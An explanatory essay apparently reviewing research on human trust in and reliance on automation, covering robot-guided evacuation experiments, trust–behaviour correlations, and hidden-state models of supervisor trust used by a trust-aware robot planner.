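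Some people comply with a robot even after considering that it may be dangerous. Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a secure building. In interviews afterwards, 15 of the individuals and groups said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. We shouldn't conclude that all 13 distrusted the robot, because they may have thought a bomb very unlikely. But their compliance alone would not have revealed that they had considered the possibility.

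### Trust without reliance

People who trust a system may have good reasons not to use it. A radiologist who is right about 95 percent of scans can trust a system that is right about 90 percent and still overrule it whenever they disagree. The effort of using a system matters too. Suppose a clerk can write a routine letter in 90 seconds but would need two minutes to instruct an AI tool to write it. The clerk may trust the tool completely and never use it. Alex Kirlik made a similar point in a 1993 paper whose title includes the phrase "why an 'aid' can (and should) go unused".

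*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found both mismatches in the same people. Eight computer science graduate students were interviewed for 60 to 75 minutes each. They compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one by a human and one by an AI system, first without labels and later with labels that were sometimes correct and sometimes swapped.

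The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI systems, but turned to the AI systems more often. They worried about bothering their teachers or looking incompetent, whereas they could ask an AI system anything in private. One student called AI "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." By the conditions for a good test, this student's use of AI at 2 a.m. is poor evidence of trust because there was no usable alternative. Avoiding a teaching assistant is equally poor evidence of distrust, because the students' worries about asking were unrelated to the quality of the answer.

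Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, but a study of eight students recruited through class forums and referrals cannot establish this. The study also used the students' own accounts of their habits rather than records of their use. One student reported using AI more than they probably should, and added that they could check its answers in private. Someone who often uses a chatbot but checks every answer relies on it less than someone who asks one question a week and copies the reply. A survey of people who use AI tools they distrust would therefore have to measure trust, frequency of use and checking in the same people.

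### Following a robot through smoke

Compliance can be difficult to interpret, as a well-known experiment shows. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after it had guided them badly. According to Wagner, who worked on the study, the 26 participants came from Georgia Tech, received $10 each and did not know there would be an emergency.

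Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of 26 participants to a conference room. It led 13 of them efficiently. It took the other 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice before it reached the right one. Each participant then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs.

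All 26 participants followed the robot. The researchers then tried more obvious failures with small groups, which brought the total to 42 people. For some of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of the six squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. So outside the dark-room group, only one of 36 people left by the marked exit.

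All 26 participants followed the robot, which Robinette and colleagues called overtrust. But if bad guidance lowers trust and lower trust makes people less likely to follow, the 13 who had seen the robot go in circles should have followed it less often than the other 13. They didn't, so either the bad guidance hardly affected their trust or they followed the robot despite trusting it less. The small groups may also have hidden a difference. If 80 percent of people would follow a robot that had guided them badly, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance that everyone in a group of 13 would follow it.

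There is some evidence that bad guidance lowers trust. In an earlier study, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) asked people online to find their way out of a virtual maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. About half reported less trust after the robot performed poorly, and their choices generally matched their reported trust. This was a better test of trust in one respect, because participants explicitly chose whether to use the robot.

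The physical experiment met the conditions less well. Participants could leave by the marked exit, but Wagner reports that few noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot, so most did not have a usable alternative. They also rated the emergency as unrealistic, so many may have thought they had little to lose. Their confusion scores changed noticeably. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including politeness and a belief that participants had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. That belief would have been understandable, since the researchers had asked them to follow the same robot a few minutes earlier.

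Other proposed explanations fall between trust and obedience. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may shift responsibility to the robot. They might do this because they expect the robot to be right, or because they don't want to be the one who chose the wrong exit.

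The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation is that participants said they trusted the robot. However, people who have just followed a robot may say they trusted it because that makes sense of what they did. In the maze study, participants could also answer "Trust was not involved in my decision". The researchers added this option because some people in pilot studies took disagreement with "I trusted the robot" to mean active distrust. It would be useful to include that option in a repeat of the evacuation experiment, along with a trust rating in the conference room, before the alarm. If the ratings were much lower after bad guidance but everyone still followed the robot, trust could not explain why they followed it.

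People might also respond differently to a robot when they have another source of guidance. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit. Most followed the crowd. They may have trusted the crowd more or simply done what others were doing. Either way, people who follow a robot when nobody else is around won't necessarily follow it in a real evacuation.

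The experiment still matters to anyone who wants to install such robots, because it shows that people may follow a robot they have just seen fail. This is a safety problem whatever their reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. A warning about the robot's limits might help people who overtrust it but do little for people who follow it because they haven't noticed another exit.

### The circularity objection

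We could object that behavioural measures of trust lead to a circular explanation. We would say that the screener passed the bag because they trusted the aid, and that we know they trusted the aid because they passed the bag. If reliance is our only evidence of trust, then trust cannot explain that reliance.

In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker recalls a similar warning by John Flach about explanations that use situation awareness. Dekker applies it to a model that links complacency to attentional bias and a loss of situation awareness.

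The objection also affects the calculation with Bayes' rule. To know that 90 percent of trusting screeners and 30 percent of distrustful ones rely on the aid, we have to identify the trusting ones by something other than their reliance. If we define them as the screeners who rely on the aid, the rates become 100 percent and zero, and reliance proves trust only because we have changed what "trust" means.

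Researchers can infer a hidden cause from its effects without arguing in a circle. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. This isn't circular if the diagnosis also predicts other things, such as a positive blood test or recovery after antibiotics. Similarly, researchers could estimate a screener's trust from the bags passed in the morning, then use the estimate to predict a questionnaire answer at lunch or how often the screener overrules a different function of the aid in the afternoon. If the estimate predicts only more of the same behaviour, "trust" is just another name for that behaviour and doesn't explain it.

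### Is trust a folk concept?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a broader criticism of explanations that appeal to states of mind. They argue that research on people and machines often uses "folk models", which replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They add that these models cannot be falsified and that people easily apply them to situations the models were never meant to cover. They propose that researchers focus less on uncertain mental states and more on characteristics of performance.

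Their main example is complacency, but the criticism also applies to some uses of trust as an explanation. "The pilots failed to take control because they trusted the autopilot" can be little more than a new label for the failure. Lee and See's diagram is also hard to falsify because it has so many factors.

In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness against the charge that they are folk models. They argued that many experiments support all three concepts and that researchers can define each in measurable terms.

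The experiments answer part of the criticism, because they show that specific claims about trust can turn out to be false. If a single level of trust controlled all behaviour towards an alarm system, two systems that reduced trust ratings by similar amounts should have similar effects on compliance. In Jackson and colleagues' drone experiment the effects differed, which counts against that claim. The criticism still applies when researchers explain away results that contradict such a claim by appealing to workload or self-confidence without having measured them.

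An airport that wants to know how many weapons its checkpoints miss can measure performance without measuring anyone's attitude. Performance data alone would not be enough for a manager who has to choose between retraining a screener and giving them a break.

Dekker also discusses a more relaxed position, which he attributes to De Winter, that researchers can keep using such concepts if they define them operationally, by how they measure them. A study could then define trust as a questionnaire score or as the percentage of recommendations that people accept. Dekker objects that a concept can be consistent with its own definition without representing anything in the world. Operational definitions also create a practical problem when two studies measure different things and call both trust.

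### Reporting trust and reliance separately

This has happened in research on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, give two examples. Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with the help of an AI system's predictions. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the prediction, and found that certain explanations of the predictions increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. Explanations improved people's understanding of the algorithm but did not affect their trust.

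The two results seem to conflict over whether explanations increase trust, but both could be correct if explanations change what people do without changing their attitude. The studies also used different tasks and explanations, so we can't be sure that the choice of measure caused the difference. A study that measured both trust and reliance in the same people would help settle this.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring trust with survey scales and reliance with behavioural measures, such as the weight of advice. They warn that researchers who measure only one may wrongly assume that it implies the other. For example, they cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

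Reporting both behaviour and questionnaire scores helps researchers decide what to investigate next, even though questionnaires can be inaccurate too. If explanations make loan officers follow an AI system's advice more often while their trust scores stay the same, a bank could test whether the explanations made the advice quicker to accept or gave officers a way to justify their decisions if a loan isn't repaid.

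## How closely trust ratings and behaviour agree

If people who report more trust in a system also depend on it more, their behaviour is at least a rough guide to their trust. Studies that record both usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 would let us calculate each person's trust rating exactly from their behaviour, while one near 0 would make behaviour almost useless for this. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for.

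### The average across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed this research and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives the average as 0.15, though its discussion section gives 0.13. With a correlation of 0.15, trust accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance in dependence. If we picked two operators at random and guessed that the one who uses the automation more also trusts it more, we would be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

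Patton's dissertation counts 14 articles on trust and dependence, and its table gives 25 correlations between the two from ten papers. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. Patton counted both switching automation on and agreeing with its advice as dependence, so some of the dependence scores include cases where people agreed with the advice by chance.

The average also combines reliance and compliance, which correlate differently with trust. In Patton's list, all nine correlations for reliance are positive, with a mean of 0.21, while four of the ten for compliance are negative and the mean is 0.13. Two of the papers give figures for both behaviours, and the correlation is higher for reliance in every sample. Perhaps people check for themselves after an alarm and act on what they find, but have little except their opinion of the aid to go on when it is silent.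 Two papers are too few to establish this.

### Changing the automation's reliability

Researchers can also change the automation and see whether trust and behaviour change with it. Patton and Wickens compared effect sizes and found that an increase in reliability that raises trust ratings by one standard deviation raises dependence by about half a standard deviation.

That response is modest, but it is about three times what we would expect from the correlation across people. With a correlation of 0.15, one standard deviation more trust goes with only 0.15 standard deviations more dependence. So either a change in trust affects behaviour more than long-standing differences in trust between people do, or reliability affects behaviour partly through something other than trust, or both. Patton cites three studies in which trust helped explain the effect of reliability on dependence.

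In one experiment, behaviour changed but trust ratings did not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, adapted Rittenberg and colleagues' colour task to measure dependence directly. Eighty participants judged whether a pattern was mostly blue or mostly orange, saw an aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for half of them and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. The switch fraction tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. These trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant alone. Trust, rated every ten trials, stayed level in both groups.

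Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. However, the switch fraction can change even when people's attitude to the aid and the way they treat its advice stay the same. Suppose a participant's first answer is right on 70 of 100 trials. When the aid disagrees, the participant switches 60 percent of the time if the first answer was wrong but only 40 percent of the time if it was right, because people tend to feel more certain of right answers. A perfect aid disagrees only with wrong answers, so the switch fraction is 60 percent. An aid that is right half the time disagrees with 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The participant switches on 14 + 9 = 23 of those 50 trials, or 46 percent.

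Ratings can also be more sensitive than behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated the reliability of an unhelpful AI assistant at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61 percent of the final trials. A reliability rating is closer to a measure of perceived trustworthiness than of trust, and people with no better idea of the answer may sensibly follow an assistant they think is poor. Even so, anyone with only the behavioural data would have overestimated these participants' opinion of the assistant.

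### Studies with higher correlations

Some of the clearest links between trust and behaviour come from a simulation in which students steered a ship past another one, with an aid that recommended which way to turn. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked the students at the end whether they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice. In the first experiment, with 72 students, trust and compliance correlated at 0.45. The second had 56 students, half of whom also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation. The correlation was 0.59 for students who saw the confidence level and 0.67 for those who did not.

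With a correlation of 0.67, the more compliant of two students would also be the more trusting one about 73 percent of the time. Pharmer and colleagues still call their correlations relatively low, because even the highest leaves more than half of the variance in compliance unexplained. The 0.67 is also imprecise, since with about 28 students in a group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.83. Only the second experiment adds to the review's evidence, because Patton's table already includes the 0.45 correlation from an earlier report of the first experiment.

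The timing of the trust question may have strengthened the link between ratings and behaviour. Students rated their trust after 40 decisions, and the next item on the form asked whether they had followed the aid's advice. Some may have judged how much they trusted the aid by what they remembered doing.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, report much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, with advice from a simulated AI system. After each of 30 problems, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. The correlations are between these ratings and how likely people were to switch to the system's answer on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower.

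We cannot compare these correlations with those in Patton's table, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating and used each group's average. Suppose people switch 40 percent of the time when their trust is 0, and this rises evenly to 60 percent when their trust is 10. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But if all the ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.13. Averaging removes the variation that makes it hard to infer one person's trust from one decision. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the details of each interaction, they could not accurately identify moments of low or high trust.

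An online experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that trust accounted for 5.8 percent of the variance in how far they moved towards an AI system's advice (a correlation of 0.24). The paper reports far higher percentages for its two measures of appropriate reliance, 24.1 percent for relative AI reliance and 21 percent for relative self-reliance. Its test statistics imply about 6 and 4 percent, so the higher figures look like correlations mislabelled as shares of variance.

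Results from a fact-checking study are harder to interpret. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire ratings of trust and agreement with an AI system. But the study had three groups, which saw different explanations or none, and the correlation within each group was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. Both results could be correct if the groups with higher average trust also agreed with the system more. However, some of the groups' averages would have to be more than two standard deviations apart, which would be an unusually large effect for a change of explanation. A later paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives the same figures but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance", so a reader could easily think that the study had compared two measures of reliance and had not measured trust.

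### Drivers and aviators

In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), trust ratings and behaviour changed together when a simulated drive became riskier. Forty drivers used an automated car that let them watch videos. They drove first in sunshine, then in heavy rain with slight swerves and half their payment apparently at stake. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 out of 7. The number of times drivers took control rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 percent.

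On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane. Trust ratings dropped by about a third after the first swerve and recovered more slowly than they had fallen. Drivers also watched the road more, but they returned to their videos as quickly as they had looked up.

Every driver had the low-risk drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because practice usually raises trust. A more serious problem is that the slight swerves made the car perform worse as well as raising the risk. A swerve might make a driver grab the wheel at once and later give a lower trust rating, without the loss of trust causing the takeover. The averages also do not show whether the drivers who lost the most trust took over most often.

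Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, found a difference in drivers' behaviour but not in their trust ratings. All 25 drivers used the same simulated car, but one group had to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brakes, while the other only had to be ready to take over if the system asked. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at the top), and treated higher scores as a sign of lower trust. The first group averaged 3.60 and the second 2.45, but the groups did not differ significantly on either of two trust questionnaires.

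Petkac and colleagues suggest that behaviour may reflect aspects of trust that questionnaires don't measure. A simpler explanation is that the first group held the wheel because the experimenters had told them to. The study's only significant correlation between hand position and a questionnaire was also in an unexpected direction, since drivers in the second group who reported more distrust kept their hands lower.

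Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Before the trials, they answered a questionnaire about their general propensity to trust technology, and after each trial they completed Jian and colleagues' checklist. Propensity scores predicted checklist scores, but neither predicted how long the aviators used the automation, whether they handed over a task unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt to do so.

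Workload and the type of task were better predictors. Aviators accepted more prompts when they reported higher workload. Without a prompt, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

Ranes and colleagues reasonably conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict what aviators will do. They also call for measures of trust that capture "behavior rather than belief", but this does not follow from their results. If aviators hand over tracking because it needs constant attention, a record of what they hand over reflects the tasks much more than it reflects trust.

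### Differences between people and changes within a person

People use rating scales differently, so comparing different people can hide a link between trust and behaviour that exists within each person. Suppose that as an aid improves, one operator's trust rating rises from 3 to 5 and their use of the aid rises from 60 to 80 percent. Another operator's rating rises from 6 to 8 and their use from 40 to 60 percent. Both use the aid more when they trust it more, but the operator with the higher ratings uses it less than the other does.

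If this explains the low average, trust and behaviour should move together over time even where they are unrelated across people. The pasteurisation experiments fit this pattern. Patton lists correlations of −0.17 to −0.23 across Lee and Moray's 18 operators, but Lee's time-series model, which combined trust with self-confidence, closely matched operators' use of automation. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers also fit the pattern, but Holland and colleagues' participants do not, because their switching changed while their ratings stayed the same. Researchers who collect repeated ratings could test this explanation more directly by reporting correlations within each person as well as across people.

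### General ratings and specific acts

Ajzen and colleagues' reasoning implies that a trust rating should predict behaviour better the more closely it matches that behaviour. The results roughly fit this pattern. Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor their ratings of the automation as a whole predicted their use of automation. Pharmer and colleagues asked specifically about the accuracy of the aid's advice and found much higher correlations. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI system's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because these studies differ in many other ways.

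Even a well-matched trust rating leaves out features of the particular decision. Pharmer and colleagues had taught their students that ships should normally turn right and pass behind each other. In the first experiment, students followed 82 percent of the aid's correct recommendations to turn right but only 61 percent of those to turn left. A single trust score per student cannot explain why the same student treated two recommendations from the same aid differently.

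The mismatch between general trust ratings and single decisions probably does not fully explain the weak correlation. Rates of compliance and reliance summarise many decisions, so a general attitude should predict them better than it predicts any single decision, but the average correlation is only 0.15.

### Noisy scores, narrow ranges and small samples

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation:

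observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust score × consistency of behaviour score)

Consistency runs from 0, for a score that is all noise, to 1. If the true correlation is 0.5, and consistency is 0.95 for the trust score and 0.6 for the behaviour score, we should observe a correlation of about 0.38. For the observed correlation to fall to 0.15, the behaviour score's consistency would have to be about 0.1, which would make it almost pure noise. Petkac and colleagues cite consistencies of 0.94 and 0.97 for their two trust questionnaires, so noise in questionnaires like these can explain very little of the gap.

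A consistent questionnaire may still measure something other than trust. Petkac and colleagues note that their two questionnaires probably capture only weakly related aspects of trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, trust ratings correlated strongly with usability ratings, so they may partly reflect how pleasant the system was to use.

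Correlations also shrink when people differ little from each other. If the correlation is 0.5 in a varied group, halving the spread of trust reduces it to about 0.28. We should therefore expect weak correlations when everyone uses the same fairly good aid. The aviators' automation was either 70 or 90 percent reliable, and they used it about equally often at both levels. Correlations were high in Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, where trust ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points on a ten-point scale. Patton's table does not give the spread of trust in each study, so we cannot tell how much narrow ranges have lowered the average correlation.

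Small samples make correlations vary more, but don't consistently push them towards zero. Two groups of six people in Muir and Moray's experiments produced correlations of −0.16 and 0.71. Weighting the correlations in the table by sample size only raises the average from 0.145 to 0.165, so small samples explain some of the spread but not the low average. Even among samples of 58 or more people, the correlations range from −0.22 to 0.45. This is more variation than we would expect from chance, so the link between trust ratings and behaviour probably differs between tasks.

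Sample size matters more when a single study finds no link between trust and behaviour. With one score per person, a study of 17 people needs a correlation of at least 0.48 to reach statistical significance, and would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in five. Repeated trials help somewhat, but Ranes and colleagues' results are still compatible with a moderate link. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.15 would take about 350 people.

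### Separate causes

Trust and behaviour may also correlate weakly because they have different causes. If so, researchers should be able to change one without the other, or both by different amounts. Patton and Wickens' finding about reliability fits this prediction, as do the effects of workload on aviators and of instructions on where drivers put their hands.

In an older study that Lee and See discuss, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people said they preferred automated aids but then underused them. Self-confidence could explain this mismatch, because someone can prefer an automated aid to other kinds of help and still prefer their own judgement to any aid. Pal and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in students, who trusted teachers more than AI systems but used the AI systems more.

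In Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's simulated plant, trust was more closely related to delegation when participants believed they were delegating to a machine than when they believed they were delegating to a person. A poor questionnaire or a noisy record of behaviour should have weakened both correlations, so the difference suggests that delegation had causes other than trust.

### What a weak correlation counts against

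A weak correlation between trust ratings and behaviour is strong evidence against using behaviour to rank people by trust. An airport that used compliance rates to decide which screeners needed a lesson on overtrust would choose many of the wrong people. The correlation is weaker evidence against using behaviour to compare two versions of an aid, because trust and dependence usually change in the same direction when reliability changes. However, the size of the change in behaviour may not match the size of the change in trust.

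A questionnaire whose scores correlate with behaviour at only 0.15 may still measure trust accurately, because trust may be just one of many causes of behaviour. But that correlation is too weak for a company that wants to forecast how much people will use its system.

A weak correlation between trust and reliance is also consistent with Lee and See's model, but gives it little support, because the model allows for almost any mismatch between the two. A harder test is whether researchers can predict behaviour better when they also measure the other factors in the model.

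Patton's own experiments began to test the model. In a simulated warehouse, participants with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a later experiment on detecting hostile ships, use depended on how heavy the workload felt and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. If trust had made no difference after Patton accounted for self-confidence and workload, that would have been evidence against the model.

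## Why modellers infer trust from behaviour, and how

Trust ratings poorly predict what a particular person will do next, but a robot or an automated car often needs that prediction. For example, if a car's software predicts that the driver will be slow to take back control, it can prompt them earlier. Engineers who build models for this purpose therefore tend to infer trust from behaviour.

### What behavioural data offer a modeller

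Behaviour can be recorded continuously. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, recorded every second whether people in a driving simulator were using the automation. At some intersections, they also asked the drivers to rate their trust, perceived risk and workload. For one driver, about five minutes of data gave roughly 300 observations of reliance but only seven sets of ratings. The 300 observations contain less information than their number suggests, because a driver who leaves the automation on for a minute produces 60 identical ones. But they show, to the nearest second, when the driver turned the automation on or off.

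Recording behaviour also doesn't interrupt the task. Jeevanandam and Jain had to pause the simulation at a red light or a stop sign to collect ratings. Dekarske and colleagues asked for ratings after each of 63 trials, and cut Jian and colleagues' trust checklist to three statements to reduce the repetition. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, warn that repeated surveys can tire people and anchor their answers to earlier ones. People may also misjudge their own trust, but this doesn't affect a log of when they switched the automation on and off.

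Finally, behavioural data are in the same units as the behaviour being predicted. If a robot's designers want to know how likely a supervisor is to interrupt it, past interruptions are direct evidence, whereas they would first have to convert a trust rating into a likelihood of interruption. Jeevanandam and Jain point out that a trust of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 may be enough for one driver to use the automation but not for another, so they estimate a separate threshold for each driver.

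These are reasons to use behaviour as data, but they don't make it a measure of trust. To infer trust from behaviour, a modeller has to assume something about how the two are connected.

### A model with a hidden trust state

A hidden-state model makes that assumption explicit. The simplest version has a trust state that is either high or low, a rule for how experience changes the state, and a rule for how likely people are to rely on the system in each state.

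Suppose a supervisor watches a warehouse robot pick up objects and can intervene at any time. We will use these invented probabilities:

| | If trust was high | If trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that trust is high after a success | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chance that trust is high after a failure | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Chance of relying on the robot | 0.90 | 0.30 |

At first, the probability that the supervisor's trust is high is 0.6. The robot then picks up an object successfully. Trust may have been high and stayed high, or been low and risen:

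0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65

The supervisor lets the robot pick up the next object too. We can now apply Bayes' rule, as we did to a single act of reliance by a baggage screener:

(0.65 × 0.9) ÷ (0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3) = 0.85

This time the robot drops the object, which lowers the estimate:

0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.60

When the robot reaches for a third object, the supervisor intervenes. The chance of this is 0.1 if trust is high and 0.7 if it is low:

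(0.60 × 0.1) ÷ (0.60 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.7) = 0.18

The model's estimate of trust has fallen from 0.6 to 0.18 without anyone asking the supervisor a question. At each step, the model also predicts how likely the supervisor is to rely on the robot. Before the third object, that probability was 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3, or 66 percent. With trust at 0.18, it is 41 percent.

Researchers estimate the probabilities in the table from data, often with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts with guessed probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each state was on each trial. It then adjusts the probabilities to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the fit to the data stops improving. The algorithm finds two states in which people behave differently, but it has no information about what the states mean. The researchers choose to call the one with more reliance "high trust".

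### Time-series, Bayesian and decision-process models

Time-series models calculate trust from earlier trust and the system's recent performance, as Lee and Moray's pump equation does. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Akash and colleagues in which trust moves towards the person's latest experience, a weighted average of their past trust, and a fixed expectation. These equations are easy to interpret, but Akash and colleagues' model needs a current trust rating to predict the next one, so it cannot estimate trust from behaviour in real time.

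A linear equation also uses the same weights for good and bad performance, although failures usually change trust more than successes do. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) therefore switch between two sets of weights, depending on how well the system is performing. They collected data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors, and fitted weights to each person, to clusters of similar people and to everyone together. Clusters are a useful compromise because assigning a new user to a cluster may take less data than estimating all of that user's weights.

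Bayesian models represent trust as a probability distribution and update it as evidence arrives, but they differ in what they use as evidence. Guo and Yang's model, from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), infers trust from the robot's successes and failures, so people don't have to be questioned repeatedly, but the model doesn't use their behaviour. Xu and Dudek's 2015 model, OPTIMo, adds the supervisor's interventions. It can also use the supervisor's trust ratings and reports that trust has risen or fallen, when available, and it allows for mistakes in the reports. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write that OPTIMo accurately predicted people's behaviour, but criticise it for leaving out risk.

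Decision-process models use the trust estimate to choose the machine's next action. Most are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which software plans a series of actions when the current state is uncertain. In this approach, called trust-aware planning, a hidden-state model like the one above supplies the probability that trust is high, and the software searches for the action with the best expected results over time. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists recent POMDPs for a robot that clears a table with a person and for an aid on simulated reconnaissance missions.

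*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) argues that computational models mostly treat trust as a matter of reliability, in simplified tasks, and this criticism applies to all of these families. Lee and See's other bases of trust, process and purpose, rarely appear. Game-theoretic models instead start from cooperation and reduced checking.

### A robot that decides when to ask for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built a trust-aware planner and tested it on people. A simulated robot with an arm collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried to collect it by itself or asked the supervisor to collect it with a joystick. When the robot tried, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and take over. The robot succeeded with 97 percent of the easy objects and 75 percent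 of the hard ones, which had obstacles in the way. The team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded, 1 when it asked for help and none when the supervisor interrupted. It lost 4 points when the robot failed.

In the first experiment, 39 students each supervised a robot through 71 attempts, and the robot asked for help at random. The researchers discarded data from six students who were inattentive or did not follow instructions. They then fitted a hidden-state model to the combined data from the rest. When trust was high, supervisors let the robot try all the easy objects and 94 percent of the hard ones. When trust was low, they let it try 97 percent of the easy objects but only 43 percent of the hard ones.

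Relying on the automation with an easy object is therefore almost no evidence of trust. Interrupting it with a hard object is strong evidence of low trust, because an interruption is then more than nine times as likely when trust is low as when it is high.

The fitted model also gives the effect of each event on trust:

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
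|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Failure with an easy object | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Asking for help with an easy object | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Success with a hard object | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Failure with a hard object | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Asking for help with a hard object | 1.00 | 0.13 |

It is plausible that success with a hard object restores trust and success with an easy one does not. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a hard object can increase trust, because the robot seems cautious. But the estimate of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. Supervisors were seldom in the low-trust state, so most of the numbers in the last column are uncertain.

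With these probabilities, the planner's best policy was for the robot never to ask for help with an easy object, and to ask for help with a hard one unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. Considering only the next object gives the same threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, the team gains 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, trying is worth 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth 1. Trying is therefore better when the probability of high trust is above 0.73. Accounting for how each action affects later trust, which is the main attraction of a POMDP, made almost no difference to the decision in this task.

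In a second experiment, the researchers analysed data from 18 new participants who each supervised both this robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Participants also reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot, averaging 50.7 on a questionnaire compared with 44.9.

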